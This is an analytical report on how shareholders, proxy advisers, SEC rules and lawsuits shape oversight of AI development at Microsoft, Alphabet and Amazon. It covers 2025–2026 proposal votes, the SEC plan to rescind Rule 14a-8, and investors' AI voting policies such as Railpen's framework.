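In 2025, investors asked Microsoft to report on whether its human rights due diligence worked when customers used its AI or cloud services to violate human rights or the laws of war. Human rights due diligence is the work a company does to find, prevent and deal with harm to people from its business. PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation* gives the full request.

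The investors pointed to reports that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's technology in attacks on Palestinian civilians. Microsoft had said its reviews had so far found no evidence that anyone had used its AI or cloud services to target or harm people in Gaza, but had admitted it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. The investors also cited Chinese start-ups that Microsoft had supported, some of which later worked with the police in Xinjiang, where China represses the Uyghur minority.

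Events before the vote strengthened the investors' case. In August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to surveil Palestinian civilians. Microsoft found evidence supporting the report and cut off the unit's access to some services in September, according to GeekWire. It is hard to credit the proposal with this change, since Microsoft acted after a press investigation and before shareholders voted.

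Institutional Shareholder Services, another large voting adviser, recommended a vote for the proposal, while Glass Lewis recommended one against. JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League, said the proposal was aligned with the movement to boycott Israel. Shareholders cast 1.34 billion votes for it, or 26.3%. Those shares were worth roughly $650 billion, while the investors who filed the proposal held about $80 million. Another 108 million votes were abstentions, about 70% more than on the surveillance proposal at the same meeting, so an unusual number of investors may have been undecided.

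Investors have refiled the proposal for Microsoft's December 2026 meeting. Microsoft published a summary of a second review in June 2026, and Investor Advocates for Social Justice now objects that the summary doesn't explain how the review worked or settle whether the military used surveillance data to choose targets. A similar request did better at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and armed forces. One co-filer says 56% of investors other than insiders supported a human rights assessment there.

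Microsoft's shareholders will also vote again on data operations in conflict areas. The other two proposals concern climate disclosure and separating the jobs of chair and chief executive, according to AktienCheck.

Both human rights proposals are about who uses AI and what they use it for. Better checks on this could lead Microsoft to lose some government contracts, but they would not directly affect how quickly it builds more capable systems.

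### Climate goals at Amazon

In 2019, Amazon launched the Climate Pledge, a promise to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2040. As You Sow, a non-profit that files environmental and social proposals, asked the company to explain how it would meet its climate commitments given the energy that AI and its planned data centres will need (As You Sow, *Vote Yes*, 2026). At the meeting, Kelly Poole of As You Sow said that Amazon's emissions from electricity had risen by nearly 40% between 2022 and 2024.

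Amazon replied that it already published the relevant information. *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (Raimonde, 2026) reported that the proponents' real aim was to get more clean energy built for AI. Poole wanted the companies to ensure that nobody built new fossil-fuel plants to power their data centres. A binding promise to do this could delay data centres in places without enough clean power, but the proposal asked only for a report. The proposal won 18.4% of votes, down from 20.1% in 2025.

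The National Legal and Policy Center took the opposite side in a proposal on the same ballot, which asked Amazon to report on the cost of its climate commitments. In the text published by PRI, the Center argued that Amazon's cloud business would have to invest heavily to stay ahead in AI and that the climate pledge added to the expense. Shareholders rejected this proposal too.

The two proposals show that a climate goal can do little to restrain an AI race. Jill Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Raimonde that a board could not consistently commit to net zero while building plants that create a climate problem. Amazon could resolve that inconsistency by weakening its pledge, and build just as quickly.

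Poole also said that the exact percentage mattered less than alerting other investors to the risk. Losing proposals can have some influence, and Raimonde cites activist campaigns that led FedEx to review its severance policy for executives and Netflix to agree to elect directors every year. Neither change cost much, and a company would probably resist far harder if investors asked it to give up data centres worth billions of dollars.

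### AI oversight at Alphabet and the workers' council at Amazon

The proposal that came closest to a check on AI development received 3.7% of votes at Alphabet in 2026. SHARE, a Canadian group that works with responsible investors, filed it for the pension plan of the United Church of Canada. It asked Alphabet to change the written duties of the board's audit committee to include formal oversight of how the company develops and uses AI. The committee would have had to consider AI risks to the human rights of users and others, according to PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*.

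The board replied that it already had enough technical knowledge and had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. The new committee met once that year, while the audit committee met 13 times. All three directors on the new committee also sit on the audit committee, and Roger Ferguson chairs both. The proposal might therefore have changed little about who oversees AI at Alphabet, but it would have given those directors a written duty to do so.

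Support among outside shareholders was about 9% to 12%, depending on which insiders the estimate excludes. Glass Lewis suggests that investors may have worried about overloading audit committees. They may also have thought the new risk committee was enough. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests that the proposal had already influenced the company, but its only evidence is that the board cited the new committee in its reply.

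Amazon's result of 0.001% has a different explanation. Joan Morris, who works at an Amazon warehouse in Georgia, asked the company to set up a council on AI and automation made up mainly of hourly and frontline workers. She made the proposal from the floor of the meeting, according to Barchart's *Amazon.com shareholders back board as Jassy touts AI, AWS growth* (2026). Institutions almost always vote before the meeting, on a form that does not list floor proposals. The form usually lets the company's representatives vote those shares as they choose on anything else that comes up, and Amazon opposed this proposal.

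Glass Lewis's figure amounts to around 100,000 shares at most, less than half as many as Andy Jassy received as pay in 2025. Most investors probably never had a chance to vote on overriding the board on AI, so the figure is almost no evidence of their views, though Glass Lewis treats it as a sign that they are reluctant to do so.

### Why average support has fallen

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. Investors could have lost interest in the risks of AI, or unpopular new proposals could have lowered the average. Comparing support for proposals that shareholders voted on in both 2025 and 2026 helps distinguish between these explanations. The Alphabet climate figures below come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* and the rest from Glass Lewis.

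| Proposal | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, climate goals | 20.1% | 18.4% |
| Alphabet, training data | 12.4% | 12.3% |
| Meta, training data | 9.9% | 10.2% |
| Alphabet, climate goals | 8.2% | 7.3% |

Support for these four proposals fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points for all AI proposals. Much of the difference comes from the workers' council and the water proposal at Alphabet, without which the 2026 average would have been about 9%. The comparison favours proposals that already had some support, because companies may leave out one that won less than 5% the first time. Still, most of the latest fall seems to come from a change in which proposals were put to a vote.

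The much larger fall in 2025 is harder to explain this way. Environmental proposals became more common that year, but Amazon's climate proposal won about twice the average, so it raised the average. Investors were also turning against proposals unrelated to AI. At Amazon, proposals on packaging waste and warehouse safety won far less support than similar ones had in earlier years, some of which had nearly passed in 2022, according to GeekWire. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street had all pulled back from supporting such proposals. Investors' declining support for shareholder proposals in general therefore probably explains much of the fall between 2024 and 2025.

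Glass Lewis also argues that investors dislike AI proposals that tell the board how to organise itself. The votes at Alphabet partly support this, since the proposal to change the audit committee's duties won far less support than requests for reports on training data and misinformation. But the water proposal was only a request for a report, and it did even worse. Outside shareholders also overwhelmingly supported one vote per share, which would change Alphabet much more than a new duty for a committee. Investors seem willing to instruct the board when they are convinced there is a problem.

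### Whether anyone has asked for a slower race

None of the AI proposals that reached a vote at Microsoft in 2025, or at Alphabet and Amazon in 2026, asked the company to slow development of its most capable systems, cap their capabilities or coordinate with rivals. The four proposals for Microsoft's December 2026 meeting do not ask for any of these either. Glass Lewis describes the subjects of AI proposals since 2024 and mentions no such request.

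Some proponents talk about a race, but they want the company to do well in it. Andrea Ranger of Trillium, which helped file the climate proposals, said shareholders wanted a strategy that preserved "both climate goals and leadership in the AI economy". At Amazon's 2025 meeting, a shareholder asked about reports that the company was scaling back its data-centre expansion. Jassy answered that it had no plans to reduce its AI investment, according to GeekWire.

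Low support for AI proposals therefore doesn't show that shareholders want the companies to race. An investor might vote against another report on energy use and still want all three companies to slow down together. But investors can't claim to have voted for restraint and lost. Large institutions could file proposals themselves, but they have left most of the filing to religious orders, small funds and campaign groups.

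A proposal could ask Alphabet to explain under what conditions it would slow down if its rivals did the same, or to support the international effort that AI employees called for in July 2026. Neither request would require Alphabet to fall behind its rivals. SEC rules might let the company leave such a proposal off the ballot, but filing one would at least show that some shareholders wanted the option of slowing down.

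### Proposals on the return from AI spending

In November 2026, SOC Investment Group, a labour-linked investor group, filed shareholder proposals for companies' 2027 meetings. Its *Artificial Intelligence* describes requests to Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and the software company Oracle, but not to Microsoft. The group asked each company to report how much revenue its AI products bring in and how much revenue it would need to earn a competitive return on its investment.

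Amazon has disclosed some of its AI revenue, although SOC says that none of the companies has. According to Barchart, Jassy told shareholders in May 2026 that AI sales at Amazon's cloud business were running at more than $15 billion a year. That figure covers only one part of the company and leaves out costs, so shareholders can't tell from it whether Amazon's investment will pay off.

Investors also can't tell from Alphabet's accounts how much of its profit comes from AI. To earn 10% a year on the $91.4 billion it invested in 2025, Alphabet would eventually need about $9 billion of extra annual profit after running costs and wear on the equipment. Profit at its cloud business rose by $7.8 billion that year, but some of that growth came from older investments and from customers who don't use AI, and some of the new equipment serves Google's search engine and other products. The report would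 help investors work out how much of the profit came from AI.

SOC also mentions dangers to other people, including job losses, surveillance and risks to society that the AI laboratories themselves call possibly existential. In its proposals, however, SOC asks whether shareholders will get their money back, not about these dangers. In a safety proposal, shareholders would ask what harm the company's AI could do to people who own no shares and what the company would do to prevent it.

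If the reports showed poor returns, investors might press the companies to build fewer data centres, which would probably slow AI development more than any of the proposals so far. Strong returns would give investors a reason to demand more spending, even if the systems were becoming more dangerous. SOC's record at Alphabet gives little reason to expect the proposal to pass there, since its 2026 request for a report on immigration policy won 1.8% of votes. But a question about profit may appeal to investors uninterested in social proposals, and Amazon has no founder who could vote it down alone.

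## Which US rules limit what shareholders can propose, say and sue over

A shareholder who wanted Alphabet or Amazon to slow its AI development would first have to get the request onto the ballot. SEC Rule 14a-8 has governed this process at US companies since 1942, and the SEC now proposes to abolish it. Other rules affect how hard a large investor can press a company in private, how investors use voting advice, and when shareholders can sue directors.

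### How a proposal reaches the ballot

Rule 14a-8 requires a company to print a qualifying shareholder's proposal in its proxy statement, so the shareholder doesn't have to pay to contact other shareholders. To qualify, a shareholder must have held at least $2,000 of stock for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one year. Each person may file one proposal per meeting, of up to 500 words including the supporting argument.

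The company can still leave out a proposal if it shows that one of 13 grounds applies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026). The most important ground for AI is "ordinary business", the day-to-day running of the company, which would normally include how many data centres to build and when to release a model. Proposals on questions of major public importance are an exception, but in February 2025 SEC staff narrowed this exception to questions that matter to the particular company. The dangers of advanced AI should pass that test at Alphabet more easily than at most companies.

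Even on an important question, a company can exclude a proposal that micromanages it, for example by prescribing methods or deadlines. A proposal that Google train no model above a certain size before 2028 would probably fail for this reason. A request for a report on when Google would slow down has a better chance, but it could also be excluded. *Apple Shareholders Stunted* (Grogan-Fenn, 2026) describes how Apple cited micromanagement against a request for a report on how AI and data centres might affect its energy strategy. The proponent withdrew the request, and Apple's 2026 ballot had no AI proposal for the first time since 2023. In 2024, more than 36% of votes at Apple supported a report on its use of AI.

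Companies can also exclude a proposal on a subject that shareholders recently rejected by a wide margin. In *Procedural Requirements and Resubmission Thresholds Under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8* (2019), the SEC proposed requiring 5% support after one vote, 15% after two and 25% after three or more, thresholds it adopted in 2020. Alphabet's training-data proposal has won about 12% twice, so the company could probably leave similar proposals out of its next three meetings. The proposal for formal AI oversight by Alphabet's audit committee won less than the 5% needed after one vote.

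These levels are much harder to reach at Alphabet because the founders' votes count toward the total. If Page and Brin oppose a proposal, it needs about 38% of the outside votes to reach 15% overall, and about 64% to reach 25%. Outside support that would allow a proposal to be resubmitted at Microsoft or Amazon can therefore be too low at Alphabet.

### What changed when SEC staff stopped reviewing exclusions

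Until November 2025, a company that wanted to exclude a shareholder's proposal usually asked SEC staff for a no-action letter, a statement that the staff wouldn't recommend enforcement if the company left the proposal out. The letter didn't bind a court, but the company and the shareholder generally accepted it as final.

On 17 November 2025, SEC staff announced that they would stop judging most requests to exclude proposals, citing limited resources after a government shutdown and the large amount of existing guidance. If a company stated that it had a proper basis for an exclusion, staff would still reply that they had no objection. A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) compares this to a rubber stamp. *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* (Keel, May and Pustulka, 2026) reports that staff stopped sending even those replies in August 2026. A company must still give the SEC and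 the proponent advance notice of an exclusion, but the SEC will not check its reasons.

This probably changed Amazon's ballot. In 2025, Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals. According to Glass Lewis, staff agreed to only five exclusions, proponents withdrew three proposals, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026, Amazon tried to exclude seven and none went to a vote. If a third of them had reached the ballot, as in 2025, shareholders would have voted on about two more proposals. Alphabet filed one exclusion notice in each of the two years.

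Shareholders submitted about 789 proposals across the market in 2026, down from 951 in 2025 (Zepralka, Perry and Walsh, *The 2026 Proxy Season*, 2026). A&O Shearman counts 627 in 2026 but finds a similar fall of 19%. Companies do not seem to have excluded proposals at a much higher rate, so some of the decline may come from proponents who did not file because they expected to lose. But AI proposals rose from 12 in 2024 to 18 in 2025 and 20 in 2026, and about 90% of them reached a vote. The change in SEC policy is therefore a weak explanation for why none of the AI proposals at the three companies asked for a slower race.

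Proponents can still challenge an exclusion in court, and they did so six times in the 2026 season after decades with almost no such cases. Three cases settled, two ended largely in the companies' favor and one in the proponent's. New York pension funds sued AT&T over a proposal on workforce diversity, and AT&T soon agreed to put it on the ballot. The religious orders and small funds behind many AI proposals would find it much harder to pay for a lawsuit.

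### The proposal to abolish Rule 14a-8

On 16 September 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind the rule. State law and each company's bylaws would then determine whether the company had to print shareholders' proposals. If the company didn't have to, a shareholder could still raise a proposal at the meeting but would generally have to send out separate voting materials, as Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) explains.

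The SEC also wants to let companies cast more of the votes on proposals that they leave off the voting form. A company could vote shareholders' shares on an omitted proposal if the shareholders returned its form without ticking a box to prevent this, even if the proponent had contacted enough shareholders to win. Proposals left off the form can do badly, as the workers' council proposal at Amazon did.

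The SEC's main argument is that it lacks the legal authority for the rule. Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets it regulate how companies and others solicit shareholders' votes, but it now argues that state law governs what shareholders may vote on. The SEC says the rule's age makes no difference because "agencies may not add to their powers by adverse possession" (quoted in National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Rule 14a-8*, 2026). If the SEC is right, it has been exceeding its authority for decades. A court will probably have to settle the question.

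The SEC also argues that the rule has not worked as intended. According to Mondaq's *The SEC's Proposals For The Rescission Of Rule 14a-8* (2026), the rule was based on assumptions that proposals would be cheap and few, that managers or shareholders would generally support them, and that state law would make clear what shareholders could propose, and the SEC finds that none of these held. It also says activists use proposals as leverage in negotiations and to pursue political or personal aims that other shareholders don't share. The failure of every AI proposal gives this argument some support, but roughly a third of Alphabet's outside votes supported the training-data proposal, so interest in it went well beyond its sponsors.

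Investors object that the SEC counted the costs and ignored the benefits. According to *Lobby Day*, an appeal by an investor advocate (McRitchie, 2026), the SEC expects companies to save $39.6 million a year, or about $49,000 per proposal, but puts no dollar value on any benefit of the rule. The yearly saving for all companies combined is less than Alphabet spent on capital investments in an average four hours of 2025. McRitchie regards proposals as a cheap early warning of risks and points out that boards can often change bylaws without asking shareholders.

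McRitchie argues that the benefits are large, citing research by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe, who found that passing a governance proposal raised a company's share price by about 1.3% more than expected. That is weak evidence for keeping AI proposals, since none has passed and most do not concern shareholders' rights. The early-warning argument fits them better, because a report on the dangers of a company's AI could be useful to other investors even if the proposal lost and the share price never moved.

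The public comment period closed on 20 November 2026, and the SEC had not taken a final vote by the start of December. In *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026), Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner expects the SEC to approve the change because Republican presidents or party leaders chose all the current commissioners. The firm also expects opponents to consider suing. McRitchie warns that the vote could come before the 2027 meetings, while A&O Shearman thinks it is unlikely to affect them.

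Microsoft has promised to keep the present eligibility thresholds for one year whatever the SEC does, which protects small shareholders' access to its ballot for that year. It made the agreement with Paul Chesser of the National Legal and Policy Center, which filed the training-data proposals, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026). Microsoft said the agreement would give the company and its shareholders a predictable process. Chesser wants other companies to do the same, and his group has filed similar requests at Oracle and Procter & Gamble.

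### How hard a large investor can press in private

Index managers rarely file proposals, so the rules on private talks matter more to them. An investor that owns more than 5% of a class of a company's voting stock must report its stake to the SEC. If it wants to influence control of the company, it must describe its plans in a Schedule 13D and update the filing promptly. Passive investors can file the much shorter Schedule 13G. Big index managers own more than 5% of thousands of companies and trade as savers add or withdraw money, so filing a 13D for each company would be burdensome.

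In February 2025, SEC staff revised their guidance on which investors count as passive. An investor can still tell a company what it thinks and how its views affect its votes. But it may lose the right to use Schedule 13G if it pressures managers to adopt a particular policy, for example by hinting that it will vote against directors unless they comply. BlackRock could therefore tell Amazon that it was worried about AI safety, but it might have to file a Schedule 13D if it gave Amazon an ultimatum to slow down.

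BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended their meetings with companies after the change. When BlackRock resumed its meetings, it began telling companies there that it did not seek control. Zepralka and colleagues report that many passive investors changed how they engage and suggest that the guidance may also affect how they vote on proposals.

The guidance matters less for smaller holders. State Street's stakes in Microsoft and Amazon and Norges Bank's stake in Microsoft are all below 5%, so none would require either form. But investors who agree to act together can count as a single holder, which makes joint pressure riskier, aside from any antitrust risk.

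The guidance also doesn't stop BlackRock or Vanguard from voting against a director. An index manager that thought the AI race was a grave danger could accept the burden of filing a 13D for Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon without doing so for every other company it owns. The guidance gives managers a reason to be cautious in private talks, but it doesn't ban them from trying to influence these companies.

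### New pressure on proxy advisers

Many institutions vote at thousands of meetings a year, so they buy recommendations from proxy advisers, chiefly Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. In 2026, social proposals averaged 34% support when ISS backed them and 10% when it opposed them, according to Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026). Cooley warns that this is only a correlation. ISS may recommend proposals that investors would have supported anyway.

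Federal officials want to reduce the advisers' influence. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the SEC to review its rules on them and consider requiring them to disclose more about their methods and conflicts of interest. In January 2026, a senior SEC official questioned whether a fund manager that routinely follows an adviser's standard recommendations meets its duty to clients. The Labor Department has also issued guidance on how pension law applies to the advisers, and Zepralka and colleagues expect this guidance to limit the advisers' business practices.

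Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires proxy advisers to disclose when they base a recommendation on anything other than shareholders' financial interests. That August, a federal judge temporarily blocked the state from enforcing it against ISS and Glass Lewis. Rules like this could make an adviser reluctant to support a proposal about harm to the public without also citing a financial risk. Large managers such as BlackRock have their own voting staff, so weakening the advisers would mostly affect smaller institutions.

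### Suing the directors

On 11 November 2026, Alphabet shareholder Phil Rosen sued 13 of the company's directors and executives, including Pichai, Page and Brin, over how Google trained its AI. He alleges that they let Google use pirated books, copied music and recordings of people's voices without permission. *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Rosen also alleges that they let Alphabet buy back $169.6 billion of its own shares at prices that did not reflect the legal risk. No court has yet tested these claims.

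Rosen's suit is a derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to Alphabet. Rosen also wants the court to order better oversight of copyright and privacy compliance, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rosen v. Pichai* (2026).

The board normally decides whether a company sues, so Rosen must either ask it to sue or show that at least half the directors could not judge the claim impartially. If the ten directors he has sued are the whole board, he must show this for at least five. One way is to show that they face a substantial risk of liability themselves. Many derivative suits fail at this stage.

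Under a 1996 Delaware decision called *Caremark*, Alphabet's directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's compliance with the law. To win on this duty, Rosen would have to prove one of three things:

- the directors made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting legal problems to the board;
- they had a system but knowingly ignored serious warnings;
- they knowingly let the company break the law, even if they expected it to profit.

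Rosen must prove more than carelessness. He cites copyright suits against Google since 2023 as warnings, along with the $1.5 billion that the AI company Anthropic paid to settle a copyright case. These suggest that the directors knew about the legal risk, but not that they knew Google was breaking the law. Courts are still deciding when companies may train AI on copyrighted works, so a director could honestly have believed that Google's methods were legal. Proof that the board knew about pirated data would help Rosen much more.

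Rosen also claims that Alphabet's proxy statements misled shareholders. For this claim, he must show that a false or misleading statement mattered to a vote and that the vote led to the company's losses. That may be difficult because Alphabet's founders could have decided every vote alone.

A suit over the AI race itself would face a bigger obstacle, because racing is not generally illegal. In 2009, a Delaware court dismissed most of a case against Citigroup's directors over losses on risky mortgages and held that the duty to monitor did not make them liable for misjudging business risk. A shareholder would have a better chance if the board had ignored safety altogether. In 2021, a Delaware court let shareholders sue Boeing's directors after two fatal crashes of its 737 MAX, partly because the board had no committee or regular process for overseeing aircraft safety. Alphabet's directors could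 probably avoid the same claim by discussing AI safety regularly, even if they decided to keep racing.

Diversified investors can't easily sue over damage a company does to their other holdings either. In 2024, a Delaware court dismissed a case in which McRitchie argued that Meta's directors should consider such damage. The court held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company.

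Lawsuits can still change how a board works. Alphabet created its new Risk and Compliance Committee as part of the settlement of an earlier derivative suit over antitrust compliance. The plaintiffs' lawyers described the committee to the court in their *Response to June 18 Court Order* (July 2025). A judge approved the $500 million settlement that September and awarded the lawyers $37 million, less than half of what they had sought, according to Law360's *In re Alphabet, Inc., Shareholder Derivative Litigation*. Critics see many such suits as a way to make companies pay lawyers to go away, Fortune (2016) reported. Rosen has filed a similar case against Apple's board. But large institutions also bring derivative suits, including an Oklahoma police pension fund that sued over Alphabet's privacy record in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Sued by Oklahoma Pension Over Privacy Breaches*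 (2026).

Some shareholders have sued for their own losses over AI products that arrived late, claiming that the companies misled them. Apple shareholders sued over delays to its AI-powered Siri assistant, and an Alphabet shareholder sued over the timing of its Gemini 3.5 Pro model. A company that has told investors when to expect a model therefore takes a legal risk if it knows that a delay for safety reasons is likely and doesn't tell them. It can reduce that risk by promising less or announcing the delay promptly.

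## How the largest investors vote and talk to the companies about AI

Large investors rarely file proposals or sue, so their influence over Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon depends on how they vote and what they ask for in private. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have supported almost no AI proposals. Norway's sovereign fund supports some of them, and several large European managers support nearly all. Very few investors of any kind have said what would make them vote against a director over AI.

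### Voting records since late 2023

*Investor Views on AI Oversight* (Stewart and Meng, 2025) compared how 35 asset managers voted on 15 AI proposals at US companies between December 2023 and February 2025. The 20 American managers supported 30% of the proposals on average, and the 15 European managers supported 77%. BlackRock supported one proposal, and Vanguard and State Street supported none. Fidelity, another very large American manager, supported more than 70%, so size does not fully explain the low support from the other three.

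Eight of the 15 proposals were at the three hyperscalers, and the table shows six of those eight. It includes Aberdeen, a British manager whose clients include pension funds. NBIM's vote on oil and gas comes from its own record, and the other votes come from Stewart and Meng.

| Proposal | BlackRock | Vanguard and State Street | NBIM | Aberdeen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023: report on AI misinformation | Against | Not in favour | For | Against |
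| Amazon, May 2024: board committee on AI and human rights | Against | Not in favour | Against | For |
| Alphabet, June 2024: study of AI-driven advertising and human rights | For | Not in favour | Against | For |
| Microsoft, December 2024: report on AI tools for oil and gas | Against | Not in favour | Against | Against |
| Microsoft, December 2024: report on AI misinformation | Against | Not in favour | For | Against |
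| Microsoft, December 2024: report on training data | Against | Not in favour | Against | For |

The reasons printed for Aberdeen's vote at Alphabet describe a different proposal, so that entry may contain an error. Allianz Global Investors, the fund manager of the German insurer Allianz, supported every AI proposal it voted on.

The Big Three could have raised support for these proposals, but probably not enough to pass them. The Amazon proposal received 10% of the vote. The three managers hold about 17% of Amazon's shares, and somewhat more of the votes cast because some shareholders don't vote. Their support would have lifted the proposal to around 30%, which a board would find much harder to ignore.

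Alphabet's 2026 results suggest that little has changed. Vanguard and BlackRock together hold about 6% of Alphabet's votes, or roughly 850 million. The proposal on customer data received 744 million votes, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, so the two managers can't both have cast all their votes for it. The proposal to give the audit committee formal oversight of AI received 461 million, which is less than Vanguard's votes alone, but that comparison is close and the estimate of Vanguard's stake comes from a 2024 filing.

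### The reasons managers give

Managers that voted against a proposal most often argued that the company already had suitable policies or disclosed enough. In 2024, shareholders asked Alphabet to make its audit committee responsible for AI, and BlackRock replied that the company "already has policies in place to address these issues." Aberdeen supported the same proposal because it would bring "beneficial clarity and accountability" without much redrafting.

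BlackRock's one vote in favour is hard to reconcile with its other votes. It supported the study of advertising and human rights at Alphabet because the proposal might speed up the company's progress on social issues. Nine days earlier, it had rejected almost the same request at Meta, saying that Meta already disclosed enough. BlackRock may have seen a real difference between the two companies, but its published reasons are too short to show what it was.

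Stewart and Meng found no manager that rejected a proposal because the issue was immaterial, meaning too small to matter to investors, but two gave similar reasons. Schroders, a British manager, saw no material near-term risk to workers from automation at the restaurant chain Chipotle. NBIM rejected the oil and gas proposal at Microsoft under a rule against proposals that don't address a material risk or an important issue for the industry. Still, most managers that voted against AI proposals accepted that the subject mattered and trusted the company to deal with it.

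### How Norway's fund chooses

Norway's fund is easier to follow than the Big Three because it publishes its votes five days before each meeting and gives a reason whenever it opposes the board (NBIM, *Our voting*). The table shows its more recent votes on AI and related human rights proposals. The Amazon and Alphabet votes come from the fund's records for each company. For Microsoft, Fouche and Adomaitis reported the vote in favour, and Skjeseth (2025), in *Norway*, reported the vote against.

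| Meeting | Supported | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, May 2025 | None | Outside review of how the board oversees AI and human rights; training data; data centres and climate |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on operating in countries with serious human rights concerns | Report on whether human rights checks on customers work |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Customer data; AI misinformation | AI oversight by the audit committee; training data; climate; water |

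The fund's votes depend more on the subject than on the company. It voted for reports on misinformation at Microsoft and Alphabet and against reports on training data at all three companies. Its stated test is whether a company appears to have "significant gaps" in how it manages or reports a risk. But it uses the same wording to explain many votes, so a reader can't tell why it found a gap in Alphabet's handling of misinformation and none in the company's handling of training data.

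The fund supported 23% of sustainability proposals in 2025, down from 34% in 2024, according to IPE, a pensions magazine.

NBIM has cast its stronger votes, such as those against directors and executive pay, over issues other than AI. In December 2024, it voted against Satya Nadella as a Microsoft director because he is both chair and chief executive. At Alphabet in 2026, it opposed executive pay and the stock plan, partly because it wants executives to hold their shares for five to ten years. At the same meeting, it voted for all ten directors, including Roger Ferguson, who chairs the two committees that oversee risk.

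### What voting policies say about AI

None of the 25 largest US asset managers or the 25 largest US public pension funds mentions AI in its voting policy, according to Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026). Majority Action is a campaign group that filed a climate proposal at Amazon in 2025, so it has an interest in finding investors too passive. But anyone can check this finding against the policies. A manager can still apply its general rules on how boards oversee risk to AI.

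The table compares the Big Three with five investors that have published a position. Its entries come from the policies that Majority Action quotes.

| Investor | Whom it holds accountable for AI | What could lead it to vote against a director |
|---|---|---|
| BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street | Voting policies don't mention AI | No rule specific to AI |
| San Francisco Employees' Retirement System | Directors or committees in charge of AI risk | Poor oversight that has materially harmed shareholders |
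| Vermont Pension Investment Commission | Directors in charge of AI oversight | Poor oversight that has materially affected shareholders |
| Railpen, a British pension manager | The director responsible for oversight | "Egregious social impact" together with inadequate governance |
| Legal & General, a British manager | A named director or committee | No trigger in its AI expectations |
| NBIM | The whole board | No trigger in its AI expectations |

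The San Francisco and Vermont funds would act under their AI rules only after shareholders had lost out, so neither rule would apply if an AI system badly harmed the public but left the share price intact. Railpen's rule covers harm to society, but it requires evidence that the harm has happened. Investors could use these rules to punish a board for a past failure, but the rules give directors little reason to fear a vote while a race is becoming more dangerous and nothing has yet gone wrong.

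None of the five positions mentions frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, or includes a question about what a company would do if a rival released a model early. NBIM comes closest because it expects boards to balance "competitive deployment of new technology" against risks to people and society, and to put extra controls on systems that could cause especially severe harm. It also wants companies to test what would happen if a system failed and to have independent experts check their risk management.

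If NBIM applied these expectations strictly, it could ask Google to explain how it weighs speed against safety before each release. NBIM's votes don't show that it does this. Its voting guidance says it may require less of companies when it votes than its general expectations do, and require more later, so a company can fall short of NBIM's expectations on AI and still get its support in a vote.

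### Railpen's framework

Railpen manages more than £34 billion for over 350,000 members, many of them railway workers. In August 2025, it published *Achieving effective AI governance*, written with the consultancy Chronos Sustainability. The framework is one of the most detailed attempts by an investor to set out what a company should do about AI.

An investor using it first decides how much AI matters to each company it owns. Caroline Escott, Railpen's head of stewardship, told Giblin (2025), in *How can investors best oversee AI-related risk?*, that this depends on whether the company develops or only uses AI, how much its operations rely on it, and how its industry uses it. If AI matters a lot or moderately to the company, the investor assesses it in four areas:

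- **Governance:** whether senior managers and the board oversee AI, and whether the company trains its staff in the risks.
- **Strategy:** whether the company has worked out how AI could change its business.
- **Risk management:** whether it has identified where AI could cause harm, planned how to deal with the most serious risks and consulted the people affected.
- **Reporting:** whether it publishes the steps it takes and discloses incidents promptly.

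The investor then raises any weaknesses with the company in private talks. If the talks fail and the company's failings are serious enough, Railpen can use its votes to sanction the company under its voting policy. Railpen also encourages investors to lobby governments for rules on responsible AI.

AI would clearly count as important to Alphabet's business. Alphabet could satisfy much of the governance test by pointing to its AI principles, its audit committee and its new Risk and Compliance Committee. On strategy, it could explain at length how AI is changing search and cloud computing. An investor would learn more from the other two areas, such as by asking which risks Google has identified in its newest models and which incidents it has not yet disclosed. But Alphabet could do well in all four areas and still release models faster than it would without competition, because the framework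 tests whether a company has a process for managing risk, and Alphabet could run that process quickly.

Railpen concentrates on short- and medium-term risks because it considers AI's long-term capabilities "virtually unknown". Most of its examples are familiar business problems such as copyright claims, data breaches and badly supervised decisions. This focus makes its framework practical for companies as different as banks and hospitals, but leaves out much of what worries people about the AI race. Railpen promises to monitor longer-term developments. It also criticises the shift towards deregulation at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, so it doesn't assume that companies will solve the problem alone.

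Investors can easily misread the risk. Railpen, for example, presents the fall in Alphabet's shares after the Bard error as a cost of AI going wrong, although investors may have been punishing Google for being too slow on AI.

### What investors ask for in private

When investors talk to companies about AI, they mostly discuss its effects on workers, the climate and human rights. The California State Teachers' Retirement System met executives of 18 companies in 2025 to learn how AI was affecting jobs in industries such as retail and healthcare, according to Majority Action. The fund also asked electricity companies about coal plants that were staying open longer because of demand from data centres. Connecticut's pension funds are asking companies how AI is changing employment.

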